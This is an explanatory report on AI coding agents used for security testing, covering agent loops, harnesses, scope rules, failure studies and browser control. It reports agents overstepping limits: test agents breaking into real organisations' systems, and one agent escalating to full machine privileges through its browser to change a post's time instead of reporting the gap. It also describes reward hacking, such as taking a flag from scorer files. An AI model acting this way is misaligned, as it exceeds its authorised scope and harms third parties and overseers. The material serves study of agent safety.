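# Coding agents with browsers and tools in security work: failures, overreach and audit

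## What does a coding agent do when it is given a security task?

An AI coding agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action on a computer, sees the result and chooses again, until it stops or runs out of budget. Companies built these agents to write and fix programs. The same skills help find weaknesses in programs, so security teams now use agents to look for flaws in web applications and networks, and AI developers use security exercises to test how much damage a new model could do. Whoever sets the task usually lets the agent decide which machines to contact, what software to install and when to give up.

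### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on permissions and the user's request. The model responds with either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a request to act, such as running a command and reporting its output. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. One instruction from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final message.

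The model only writes text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions. The operator can therefore record or block an action at the harness.

Because the harness sends the entire history back each time, the prompt keeps growing. Suppose each action adds 1,000 tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word). After 200 actions the prompt is 200,000 tokens long, and the harness has sent the model 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) tokens in total, or about 20 million. Bolin explains that reusing earlier computation for the unchanged part of the prompt makes the computation needed to run the model grow roughly linearly. The prompt must still fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call, including its answer. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter stand-in. An early version used a written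 summary. If a summary drops a detail, such as a password or a line about forbidden machines, that detail is no longer in the model's prompt.

The budget is a separate limit on the whole run, which is one attempt at one task from first instruction to stop. Operators set it in tokens, hours or money. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers runs of up to 100 million tokens each, which relied on compaction to last that long. Agents do not always use their full budget. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran their own agent, ARTEMIS, on a university network for 16 hours. Codex signalled that it was finished on the same network in under 20 minutes.

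### Shell, browser, sub-agents

Most of an agent's actions are shell commands, lines of text that the operating system executes. Codex's shell tool takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. An agent with this tool can do nearly anything a person at a terminal can, including writing and running new programs. In the university study, the agents and the human testers worked from the same kind of machine, running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security tools.

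Many web applications only work properly in a browser, and there are three common ways to let an agent use one. The agent can write code that controls the browser, for example to open a page or fill in a field. The harness can instead convert the page's structure into a text list of links, buttons and fields, from which the model picks. Or the model can receive a screenshot and reply with a position to click. Some agents have none of these options. ARTEMIS, for example, could not operate graphical pages and worked from the command line.

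An agent can also start sub-agents, which take on parts of the task. In ARTEMIS, the supervising agent has fifteen tools, none of them a shell. It can start, question and stop sub-agents, read their logs, keep notes and a to-do list, search the web, submit a finding and end the session. Sub-agents built on Codex do the hands-on work, and Lin and colleagues counted up to eight active at once. A separate module writes the instructions for each sub-agent, and the researchers call this step critical for keeping the system within bounds. A new sub-agent has no other source for those bounds unless the harness supplies one.

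An agent's tools can have different restrictions. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a run from affecting anything else. The sandbox does not cover external tools that the user has added, and Bolin says those tools are responsible for enforcing their own guardrails. An agent that cannot reach the internet through its shell may therefore still be able to reach it through another tool.

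### Which tasks touch real systems

In a capture-the-flag task, the agent must break into a prepared system and retrieve a secret string, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the usual form: a fictional scenario, a flag on another machine in the network, and no prescribed method. Anthropic began its own cyber testing in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 such challenges. These tasks are easy to score because the scorer, the program or model that decides whether a run has solved its task, need only check a string. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers make these challenges solvable, with a single attack path, whereas a real system may have no exploitable flaw. An agent that has been through many such exercises therefore has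 some reason to assume that a way in exists and to keep looking for it.

A cyber range is a larger environment, a simulated network built for security exercises. The Last Ones, the range used in the 100-million-token runs, imitates a company network. Completing it takes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and ends with stealing data from a protected internal database. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) includes a simulated technology company with 30 machines in four subnets (blocks of neighbouring network addresses).

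Vulnerability research is harder to classify. The agent searches a program for unreported flaws, and Anthropic names CyberGym and ExploitBench as benchmarks of this ability. Thousands of organisations may use the program, in which case any new flaw is real. But the agent normally examines a copy on an isolated machine, so the work need not touch anyone's running system.

In a penetration test of a live system, the tester attacks a working network with its owner's permission, to find security holes before someone else does. Deng and colleagues list the standard phases as gathering information, identifying services and entry points, gaining access, and then extending that access to further accounts and machines. Lin and colleagues studied a network of about 8,000 machines that staff and students depended on. A large scan can overload a service there, and a careless test of a database can destroy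 its contents.

For the other three kinds of task, the separation from real systems depends on how well the sandbox works. That separation has failed, most visibly in 2026, when test agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations' systems during exercises.

The failure matters more because developers often run these tests with safeguards switched off. A released model normally comes with monitoring and with classifiers, separate programs that screen its use for abuse. Anthropic leaves these out of capability tests because a blocked request would not show what the underlying model can do. A refusal by the agent can also hide what the model can do. In the university study, two agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused the task and ended with no findings. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models, refused nothing, and submitted eleven findings in each of two configurations, of which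 nine were valid in one and six in the other.

A model keeps its safety training when its safeguards are switched off in this sense. The models in Anthropic's incidents still had theirs, unlike the "helpful-only" versions that the company sometimes tests. But without classifiers, containment has to prevent the harm they would have blocked, and Anthropic concedes that such testing is safe only if it is properly contained. It also maintains that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the intrusions, but its account reports no test of this claim.

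### What a human tester gets, and what an agent gets

A human penetration tester works within a scope, meaning the systems, methods and accounts that the person who set the task has authorised. The document that sets out this scope is usually called the "rules of engagement", which NIST (2008), the US standards institute, defines as "detailed guidelines and constraints established before the start of a security test".

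NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* contains a thorough template for a document that sets the terms of a security test. The document names the testers, the addresses they may attack and the systems they must leave alone, such as a payroll database too important to risk. It also lists forbidden activities unambiguously. Senior management and the leader of the test team sign it. If another company hosts part of the network, that company usually has to consent in writing too. Before they begin, testers should check that the public addresses on their list belong to the client. They take any questions about scope that arise during the test to a named contact, and they need specific permission, normally in writing, to depart from the plan.

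The university study followed this pattern. Lin and colleagues limited the scope to 12 subnets, which excluded contact with the university's other systems, outside vendors and cloud providers. They also ruled out phishing, locking people out of their accounts and anything that might cause an outage. The human participants could ask questions on a video call and had instructions to pause and ask permission before any action more likely to do harm than good.

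The paperwork also has a legal purpose, because unauthorised access is a crime in most countries, even when the intruder takes nothing. Article 2 of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime requires each party to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right", and authorisation gives a tester that right. According to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), 82 states were parties by July 2026. The Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013–2025* (2026) found that 134 states, or 69% of UN members, had most of the convention's offences in domestic law by the end of 2025, and another 47 had some of them.

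An agent often gets a few lines of prompt. In the simulated company of *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacking agent received only login details for its own attack machine and some outward-facing addresses. NIST describes nearly the same setup for human tests that imitate an outsider, where the tester is told nothing about the target except its addresses. The human tester still has the signed document, though. In the exercises that went wrong at Anthropic, the prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. It also set no limits on where to look for the flag. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating what was in and out of scope would probably have kept the model off the internet, which is plausible but so far unconfirmed.

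Asking is also harder for an agent. In the loop Bolin describes, an agent asks the user a question by sending a final message, so the work stops until somebody answers. In an unattended test nobody answers, and the scorer cannot distinguish a cautious question from giving up. A harness could offer a tool for questions, but someone would have to be available to reply.

Lin and colleagues saw no agent go out of scope in the university study. Most of the agents received written instructions as well as the list of subnets, ARTEMIS checked each finding against the scope before submitting it, and a researcher watched every session and could end it. The study had only a handful of runs and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the agents stayed in scope because of the instructions, the particular models or luck.

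### A run against a practice shop

In an invented example, a tester sets up a practice web shop at one address on a closed training network. The tester gives an agent the address, says that a flag is in a note on one of the administrator's orders, and asks the agent to retrieve it. The tester intends the agent to use its own machine, the training network's software store and the shop, but has not written that down. The table sorts the agent's actions into task work and infrastructure work, which is installing, repairing or building what it needs to do the task.

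| | What the agent does | Kind of work | A wrong turn that would leave the scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Requests the shop's front page from the shell | Task | Unlikely here |
| 2 | Checks which services answer at the shop's address | Task | Checking the neighbouring addresses too |
| 3 | Tries to open the shop in a browser, which fails to start because a component is missing | Infrastructure | Unlikely here |
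| 4 | Installs the component from the training network's software store | Infrastructure | Finding a way to the public internet to download it |
| 5 | Writes a small program that logs in and keeps the session open | Infrastructure | Sending the login details through an outside service |
| 6 | Registers as a customer and places an order | Task | Following the checkout page to a real payment company and testing that |
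| 7 | Starts a sub-agent to read the code that the shop sends to the browser | Task | Leaving the limits out of its instructions, so that it probes outside services named in the code |
| 8 | Asks for another customer's order and receives it, which reveals the flaw | Task | On a live shop, copying more customer records than the proof requires |
| 9 | Finds a staff password in that order's notes and leaves it alone | Task | Trying the password on another machine |
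| 10 | Uses the same flaw to read the administrator's order, then submits the flag | Task | Taking the flag from the scorer's files instead |

The wrong turn at action 10 is called reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by a route the task was not meant to allow. The others are overreach in the ordinary sense of acting outside the scope, whether or not the agent knows it. Most of them would look like sensible next steps to someone who had read only the three sentences. An attacker hopes to find a staff password, and in a cyber range, using it on the next machine might be the intended solution. At action 9, a human tester would check the list of excluded systems or call the contact.

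Three of the ten actions in this example are infrastructure work, but that proportion is not based on any measurement. The distinction is also slightly unclear, since starting a sub-agent could count as either kind. Action 4 matters most because the agent has not attacked anything yet and is only trying to get a browser working, but a missing component already leads it to look for a way out of the training network.

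## Why does so much effort go into setup and tools instead of the task?

An agent often starts a run on an unfamiliar machine and discovers that something is missing, such as a browser component, when a command fails. Each repair uses up actions, time and space in the prompt. The same problem would rarely delay a human tester for long, because testers bring a machine they have used before. Researchers have studied the problem mostly by reading transcripts, the records of what an agent did during a run. Many of these studies cover only failed runs, so they count what stopped the agents but do not measure where the effort went.

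### Why 200 attempts failed

Deng and colleagues surveyed 28 systems from 2023 to 2025 and ran five of them on three benchmarks. The first, XBOW, has 104 short web challenges. The second has 13 practice machines that the agent must take over completely. The third, GOAD, simulates a company's Windows network with five machines. Two of the researchers separately labelled transcripts of 200 failed attempts, 40 from each system. They created the categories as they went and settled disagreements by discussion, but they do not report how often they disagreed.

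The paper sorts the failures into two groups. In a capability gap, the agent describes the right attack but cannot carry it out, for example because a program is missing. In a complexity barrier, the agent has used its tools successfully but loses its way in the task. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Failure | Group | Share | Transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
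| Missing tool or wrong syntax | Capability gap | 26% | 52 |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | Capability gap | 16% | 32 |
| Forgotten context | Complexity barrier | 18% | 36 |
| Early commitment to one attack path | Complexity barrier | 16% | 32 |
| Poor balance between exploring and attacking | Complexity barrier | 12% | 24 |
| Failure to join steps into a chain | Complexity barrier | 12% | 24 |

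Capability gaps, which better tooling resolves, account for 42% of the failures, and complexity barriers, which persist regardless of tooling, account for 58%. The split depends heavily on task length. Deng and colleagues attribute 68% of failures to capability gaps on XBOW, where a solution usually takes one to three steps. On GOAD, where a solution takes five to ten steps, they attribute 79% to complexity barriers.

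The 68% figure for XBOW may be too high. When the researchers gave PentestGPT, one of the five systems, the tool documentation it lacked, its completion rate on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%. That eliminated about 15% of its failures (11 of 73 percentage points). However, they added only documentation and instructions, not a full set of working tools, so the 68% figure could still be right.

### Missing tools, wrong syntax and failed installs

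Security programs take precise options, and a model often writes the command from memory. One wrong option can make the command fail or return useless output. *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) records why three general models and three purpose-built systems failed. The table shows the main reasons as percentages.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | AutoAttacker | PentestGPT | PenHeal |
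| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored the right password-guessing strategy at first | 50 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Got stuck in a loop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinterpreted a tool | 8 | 5 | 20 | 18 | 8 | 5 |
| Lacked understanding of the context | 5 | 5 | 15 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Made syntax errors | 8 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Met "access denied" errors | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
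| Met dependency conflicts | 0 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The percentages in the full list of reasons for AutoAttacker add up to 251%, so one attempt can evidently count under several reasons, and the figures are not comparable with the shares in the first table. They do show that AutoAttacker, PentestGPT and PenHeal differ widely even though all three used GPT-4. PenHeal looks up reference material before it writes a command, and Huang and colleagues credit this for its low rate of syntax errors.

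A missing tool can lead to further mistakes. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, gives an example in its preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o. The agent found that jq, a small program for reading structured data, was unavailable and switched to Python. It then sent a shell command to the Python tool, which only returned the text of the command. The agent attributed this to misreading the file and went back to the shell to print it again. METR says such slips generally did not change the outcome of a run, but they still used up actions.

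Installing a missing tool can be harder than working around it. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) explains why software analysis tools are difficult to set up. The tool needs particular compilers and libraries, and the program under examination often needs special settings before the tool can read it. If two tools need different versions of the same library, installing one can break the other, which is called a dependency conflict. A tool that runs without an error message may still produce nothing meaningful. If the agent takes an empty result from a badly configured scanner to mean that the target has no flaws, it will stop looking in the right place. An agent that cannot install what it needs may also look for it outside its scope.

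### Repairs that repeat

After a command fails, the agent has to decide whether to fix it, try something else or stop. A failed fix gives it another error message to respond to, and in the basic loop only the budget limits the number of attempts. METR saw this when it corrected one kind of mistake by hand in ten failed GPT-4o runs. Four of the runs then succeeded, but in three of the other six, the agent repeated the same or nearly the same action until it ran out of tokens.

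Huang and colleagues attribute 68% of looping and repetition to instructions with no explicit stopping condition, 22% to parts of the system that do not share what they have done, and 10% to a tendency to repeat "safe" steps. These percentages are rough, because tracing a single bad command to its cause takes a lot of judgement. But the table above supports the general idea that system design matters, because only AutoAttacker got stuck in loops.

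Simple remedies helped. A check that skips unnecessary or completed steps raised the share of subtasks completed by 7 to 14 percentage points in the three purpose-built systems. Letting the system revise its plan after a failure added 11 to 27 points.

A rule that makes agents stop sooner has a drawback, since some agents already stop too soon. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs by four models, 100 each, with a limit of 25 turns per run. In 52 of its runs, the Qwen model declared the attack complete before it had exploited all the services. GPT-4o-mini did so in 21 runs and reached the turn limit in another 23. Spending five turns on a broken tool would use up a fifth of that limit.

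### Credentials and sessions that go missing

In a long run, the agent has to remember passwords, open ports and the machines it can already reach, and keep logins and connections alive. If it forgets a password it found an hour earlier, it may search for it again or try to get in some other way. If a login expires, the agent may mistake the resulting error for a sign that its attack does not work. Details can also go missing when an agent hands work to a sub-agent.

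*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard by having people carry out the steps the models proposed. Across 195 trials, lost session context was the most common cause of failure, with 74 cases compared with 55 for wrong commands. The models also focused too much on their most recent work and neglected openings they had found earlier. *VulnBot* (2025) reports the same leading cause of failure in 220 experiments with open-source models.

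Larger context windows have removed part of the problem. The original PentestGPT had a module that summarised text to fit a small window. Deng and colleagues' 2026 study calls this a workaround that matters much less once a model accepts a million tokens. Forgetting was still the largest complexity barrier in the study's 200 transcripts, since a model can fail to act on a password that is still in its prompt.

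In one test, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received 50 short penetration-testing instructions, each with one correct response. Real tool output came before each instruction and filled the prompt to between 10% and 90% of the context window. Accuracy stayed above 90% until the window was 40% full, then fell to 78% at 60% and 61% at 80%. In 42% of the failures past the 40% mark, the model ignored relevant information from earlier in the prompt. If the 40% threshold applies to each model, a window of 128,000 tokens gives about 51,000 tokens of reliable space and a window of a million gives 400,000. A larger window would then delay the forgetting but not prevent it. The exact figures probably do not hold for current models, but *MazeRunner* (2026), which describes a more recent system, still lists forgotten credentials and ports among its five classes of failure.

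The harness also affects how much of its earlier work an agent forgets. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) tested the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in three harnesses on ten vulnerability-discovery tasks. The model solved all ten with OpenCode for $8.58, five with Cybench's agent for $49.34, and five with EnIGMA for $21.06. Cybench's agent and EnIGMA cut off older history, which may force the agent to repeat its analysis. The harnesses differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of cutting history.

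Evidence is mixed on the obvious remedy of storing important facts outside the prompt and supplying them when relevant. Deng and colleagues got better results from such a store, as the next part describes. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tested two versions of a "coverage memory" for penetration-testing agents. Both added cost without improving the outcome on the targets tested.

### Staying too long on one path

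PentestGPT's attempt on Falafel, one of the practice machines, is an example of early commitment. It extracted scrambled passwords from the machine and tried 47 times to crack them with different word lists and rules, failing each time. According to Deng and colleagues, the state of its context by then kept the model from going back to the format of the scrambled text, which pointed to an easier way in. The 47 attempts count as wasted task work, although any scripts an agent writes or repairs for a hopeless path are infrastructure work.

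Deng and colleagues think that all the complexity barriers share a root cause, which is that agents cannot tell how difficult a path is while they are on it. An agent does not know whether success is three steps away or thirty. This could also explain the opposite fault, in which an agent keeps gathering information and never attacks.

Their own system, PentestGPT v2, has three additions. The first is a tool layer with fixed forms for calling 38 security programs, which catches invalid commands before they run and puts the output into a standard structure. It also retrieves documentation and tries alternatives when a preferred tool fails. The second is a planner that scores the difficulty of each path from 0 to 1:

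difficulty = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

H is the model's estimate of the steps remaining, scaled so that the longest current path has H = 1. E is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for a guess to 1 for a working login. C is the fraction of the context window in use, and S is the success rate on that path so far. When the score is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information. When it is below 0.3, the agent attacks, and in between the model decides which to do. The agent drops a path that still scores above 0.8 after three attempts. Suppose the longest path rests on a guess, the window is 60% full and the success rate is 0.1. The score is 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.81, which is high enough for the agent to drop the path after three attempts. The third addition is a store for machines, services, credentials, sessions and vulnerabilities.

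An agent with only a shell and GPT-5.2 completed 54% of XBOW and took over two of GOAD's five machines. Adding the tool layer raised XBOW to 68% and left GOAD unchanged. Then adding the planner raised the results to 77% and three machines, and adding the store raised them to 85% and four.

This pattern roughly fits the division into capability gaps and complexity barriers. The tool layer helped most on the short tasks, raised the result on the 13 practice machines only from eight to nine, and made no difference on GOAD. But the results are only modest evidence for the root cause, because the team tested its own system, added the parts in a fixed order, and saw gains of just one machine at a time on GOAD. The plain agent scored 54%, while four older, more elaborate systems scored between 50% and 61% with the same model. Much of their design had apparently compensated for weaknesses that newer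 models no longer have.

With the additions, PentestGPT switched paths after an average of 5.1 steps, compared with 12.4 for the original version. On XBOW, the new version needed a median of 12 model calls per task, compared with 15.6 for the older systems. On GOAD, it made 18% more calls than the older systems but compromised more than twice as many machines.

An agent that gives up sooner sometimes abandons the right path. On one practice machine, the new version correctly identified an undocumented game protocol as the target, but dropped it after three failed attempts and never took over the machine. In tuning runs, the chosen settings wrongly dropped 2.8% of paths and let the agent waste about four attempts on hopeless ones. A stricter setting halved the wasted attempts but wrongly dropped 8.4% of paths.

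### How large is the overhead?

The overhead share is the amount of infrastructure work in a run divided by all the work in it. The unit can be actions, tokens or minutes:

overhead share = infrastructure work ÷ total work

The choice of unit can change the answer a lot. The table describes an invented run of 100 actions against the practice shop. As before, each action adds 1,000 tokens to the prompt, so action 50 uses 50,000 tokens.

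| Actions | What the agent does | Kind of work | Minutes | Tokens sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–10 | Looks at the shop and its services | Task | 10 | 55,000 |
| 11–30 | Gets the browser working | Infrastructure | 60 | 410,000 |
| 31–70 | Explores accounts and orders | Task | 40 | 2,020,000 |
| 71–80 | Repairs its login program after the session expires | Infrastructure | 20 | 755,000 |
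| 81–100 | Confirms the flaw and retrieves the flag | Task | 20 | 1,810,000 |

The share of a run that goes to infrastructure work depends on how it is measured, so a published overhead share would mean little without its unit. Here, infrastructure work takes up 30 of the 100 actions. It takes 80 of the 150 minutes, or 53%, because installing software is slow. But it uses only 1,165,000 of the 5,050,000 tokens, or 23%, because most of it happens early, while the prompt is short. If the same 30 actions came at the end of the run, they would use 51% of the tokens.

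If the shop can't be tested without a browser, some of those 20 actions were unavoidable, so a high share is not necessarily a sign of waste.

There appears to be no published figure for the share of effort that goes to overhead in penetration testing. The closest evidence is Lu and Chen's study of 200 transcripts of agents looking for flaws in open-source programs. They sorted 32,924 model requests by purpose, with "environment setup and repair" as its own category. Reading and locating code took 43.1% of the 776.6 million tokens, reasoning about the flaw took 17.3%, and helper models took 7.0%. The other 32.6% covers setup and repair plus five other categories, so overhead probably used well under a third of the tokens.

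Penetration tests could easily involve a larger share of work on setup and tools than Lu and Chen's study did. The agents in that study received the program's code, a working copy to attack and a set of installed analysis tools, and they did not have to move through a network.

The same study counted obstacles in the 67 runs that failed. Each run counted as one unit, split equally among its obstacles if it had several. Most of the trouble came from the security problem itself, with 27.0 units for reasoning about the flaw and 19.0 for understanding the code. Even with the tools installed, problems with the environment accounted for 11.0 units and problems with tool calls for 3.5, together about 22% of the total.

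Any such measurement depends on how the researchers define the categories. Lu and Chen first counted some requests as general code reading and later moved them to reasoning about the flaw, which lowered the share for code reading from 55.8% to 43.1%. The share of effort classed as overhead would similarly depend on whether a repeated login, for example, counts as setup or as part of the attack.

Researchers also discard some runs before counting results. *Big Enough to Break Out* excludes trials in which a service failed to start or a virtual machine had the wrong settings, because these trials don't measure the agent's reasoning. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, errors at the model provider spoiled 39 of the 100 Claude runs, and the researchers had at first reported such errors as refusals. Leaving these runs out makes sense in a test of ability, but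 someone who pays for an agent's time still has to pay for them.

### When building a tool pays

Agents can write programs quickly, which makes it tempting to build a general tool where one command would do. Building a tool pays if

number of uses × saving per use > cost of building

Suppose an agent writes a program that can log in to any web shop and fetch any order. Writing and debugging it takes 40,000 tokens, and each use saves 2,000 tokens compared with typing the commands. The agent has to use the program more than 20 times to save tokens overall. If it fetches only six orders, it uses 28,000 more tokens than it would have by typing the commands. A short script for a single shop might take 3,000 tokens and save 1,500 per use, for a net saving of 6,000 tokens over six orders. If the general program has only an even chance of working, the agent would need to plan on more than 40 uses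 to expect a saving.

The agent has to guess in advance how many times it will use a tool or setup, and the number may be zero if the path turns out to be a dead end. This guess depends on judging difficulty, as does avoiding early commitment, so an agent that is bad at one is likely to be bad at the other.

None of the transcript studies above applies this test to tools that agents build for themselves. The nearest evidence is from Lu and Chen, who gave their agents four ready-made methods for saving effort, such as a searchable map of the code. They compared each of 160 runs that used a method with a run on the same task without one. Both runs succeeded and the run with the method cost less in only 39 pairs (24.4%).

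One of the methods, Revelio, produces a ranked list of possible flaws for the agent to check. With Codex, it cut the cost of the main model to 0.61 times the original. Preparing the list added another 0.54, so the total was 1.15 times the original and the method did not break even on cost. But Codex solved all ten tasks instead of eight, and the total time fell from about three and a half hours to 50 minutes, so someone in a hurry could reasonably accept the extra 15%.

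The calculation also changes if later runs can reuse the tool. Over 100 runs with six uses each, the general login program would save 1.2 million tokens and still take 40,000 to build. That favours installing tested tools before the agent starts, as long as later runs need them.

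## What goes wrong when the agent works through a web browser?

Once the browser starts, the agent still has to work out what is on the page and act before the page changes. It also has to ignore any text planted there to mislead it. Each method of browser control handles these problems differently, because each gives the model a different version of the page.

### What the model sees

The server sends code and data. The browser runs the code, builds a structure of elements in memory and draws the result on the screen. A harness can give the model the page as it exists at any of these stages.

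| Version of the page | What the model receives | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page structure (HTML) | The elements as text, including link addresses and hidden fields | How the page looks, such as a pop-up covering a button, and words inside images |
| Accessibility tree | A shorter list of text, buttons and fields, which browsers prepare for screen readers | Hidden fields, code, and controls that the developer did not label |
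| Screenshot | The picture a person would see | Link addresses, hidden fields, and anything further down the page |
| Network traffic | The requests and responses that pass between browser and server | The layout, and anything that happens only inside the browser |

These differences can determine whether an agent finds a flaw. If the practice shop's server sends an order's notes but the page never displays them, the staff password in those notes appears in the network traffic but not in a screenshot.

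A model can also overlook text that appears in every version of a web page. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models spot malicious instructions in web pages, and checked that each instruction appeared in all versions of its page. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, caught 73.7% of the attacks in its best single text version and 87.7% when a catch in any of three text versions counted, although counting that way also adds false alarms. Some models did much worse on screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano's detection score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 78 on its best text version to 38 on screenshots.

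### What the current scores measure

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using evidence from an email account, a bank's website and an old report. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The tasks are office and professional work, not security tests, but they require many of the same browser skills. The agents work from screenshots and can take up to 500 steps.

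The tasks average about 27 checkpoints each. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes a later system, defines binary accuracy as the share of tasks with a final score of 1 and partial accuracy as the average score over all tasks. The best agent in the original tests, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial accuracy of 54.8%.

Even infrequent errors can produce a large gap between an agent's average partial score and the share of tasks it completes. Suppose each task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and the agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Its partial score would average 95%, but it would complete only about 25% of the tasks (0.95^27).

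OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 72.6% for Astra, 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.2% for Claude Opus 5. These are partial scores, so they can't be compared with the 20.6%. Even the 54.8% is not strictly comparable, because OpenAI used a later version of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without internet access.

A partial score also can't be converted into a completion rate. Opus 4.8 averaged about 43% on the tasks it did not finish. Astra would have completed about 52% of its tasks if it also averaged about 43% on unfinished ones, but only about 9% if it averaged 70%.

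The tools matter too. *LongHorizon-Harness* combines clicks with shell commands, whereas the main original agents typically relied on the graphical interface alone.

### When a plain web request works better

An agent often doesn't need a browser. It can send the server a single web request from the shell and read the raw response. This takes up little of the prompt, does not depend on the page layout, and is easy to repeat exactly. It also bypasses any checks that run only in the page. The practice shop would never show a customer a link to someone else's order, so the agent has to request that order directly to find out whether the server blocks it.

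An agent needs a browser when code builds the page after it arrives, when logging in involves several sites, or when a flaw takes effect only in a visitor's browser. ARTEMIS could not operate graphical pages, so it could not test these cases properly.

*OSWorld 2.0* provides some evidence about how many tokens each approach uses. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its budget on code, files and direct requests to services, while Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between those methods and the visible interface. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 13.9%, but GPT-5.5 wrote only about a quarter as many tokens. Opus 4.7 completed 18.2% when it could combine several actions in one step, which GPT-5.5 was already doing.

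The two models also made different mistakes. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote a protected row. Opus kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval in another application. The comparison used one run per model, so it can't separate the effect of the method from other differences between the models.

### Expired logins and pages that change

A website usually recognises a visitor by a session cookie, a short string that the browser attaches to each request. When the session expires, many sites return the login page instead of an error. The login form is obvious in a screenshot, but an agent that sends plain requests may see an apparently successful response without the record it wanted and conclude that the record does not exist.

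Security tests are especially likely to end their own sessions, for example by changing a password or locking an account. Logging in again may require a code from a phone that the agent does not have. A harness can make the agent less likely to mistake a lost session for a failed attack by checking that the agent is still logged in, for example by looking for the account name, before the agent gives up. *OSWorld 2.0* labels its tasks with ten kinds of difficulty, but expired logins are not among them, so its results can't be used to estimate how often this problem occurs.

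Many pages keep loading or rearranging themselves after they first appear. An agent that reads the page too early may find an empty frame, but waiting takes time, and it made up 13.9% of all actions in the *OSWorld 2.0* analysis. A screenshot can also be out of date by the time the model responds. In one task, a promotional pop-up moved around a booking site. The agent could see the close button, but the button had moved by the time the agent clicked. Clicking an element by its identity in the page structure avoids this mistake, though the reference can become invalid if the page rebuilds itself.

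Sometimes the facts of the task change as well as the screen. While agents worked on the purchase-order task, new messages overrode an earlier rule and then changed the budget, and some agents continued with the old plan. In a penetration test, a similar message might remove a machine from the scope. Only 10 of the 108 tasks include changes like this, and only six have a continuously changing screen, so the benchmark is better evidence of how these failures happen than of how common they are.

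Human-verification checks, such as picture puzzles, are designed to stop automated visitors. *OSWorld 2.0* hosts its own websites partly to avoid such blocks, so agents could do worse on the live web. The checks can also lead a security agent out of scope, because another company often runs them and may not have agreed to a test. The site owner can prevent this by turning off the check for the test account.

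### Clicks that change live data

On a live site, one click can send a payment, delete a record or email a customer. The button's label does not always make this clear, and the action may be irreversible. *OSWorld 2.0* reports harmful side effects even during ordinary work. One agent published a code project without noticing that a file in it contained a secret key. Another noticed that about 398 MB of disk space remained and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway.

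Newer models may be more careful. OpenAI tested several models on computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour. The failure rates were 2.4% for Astra, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding an automatic reviewer of the agent's actions lowered Sol's rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. These are a developer's results on its own internal benchmark of unusually difficult tasks, so they don't estimate how often accidents happen in normal use.

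The danger is greater if the agent works in the user's own browser, because it can use every account the user is logged in to. A website generally cannot distinguish the agent's requests from the user's, so it lets the agent do whatever the user may do and logs the actions under the user's name. A tester's browser might be logged in to company email, a cloud provider and another client's systems, so the agent could leave the scope of the test just by following an ordinary link. Using a fresh browser profile with limited test accounts greatly reduces this risk but takes more setup.

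### When the page lacks a function

In its technical report on the July 2026 incident in which its test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI describes a training task that required an agent to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site with a particular "updated" time. The interface had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, gained full privileges on the machine through its browser, and changed the time, rather than reporting the problem as a person usually would. It received a positive reward, which can make similar behaviour more likely in later runs.

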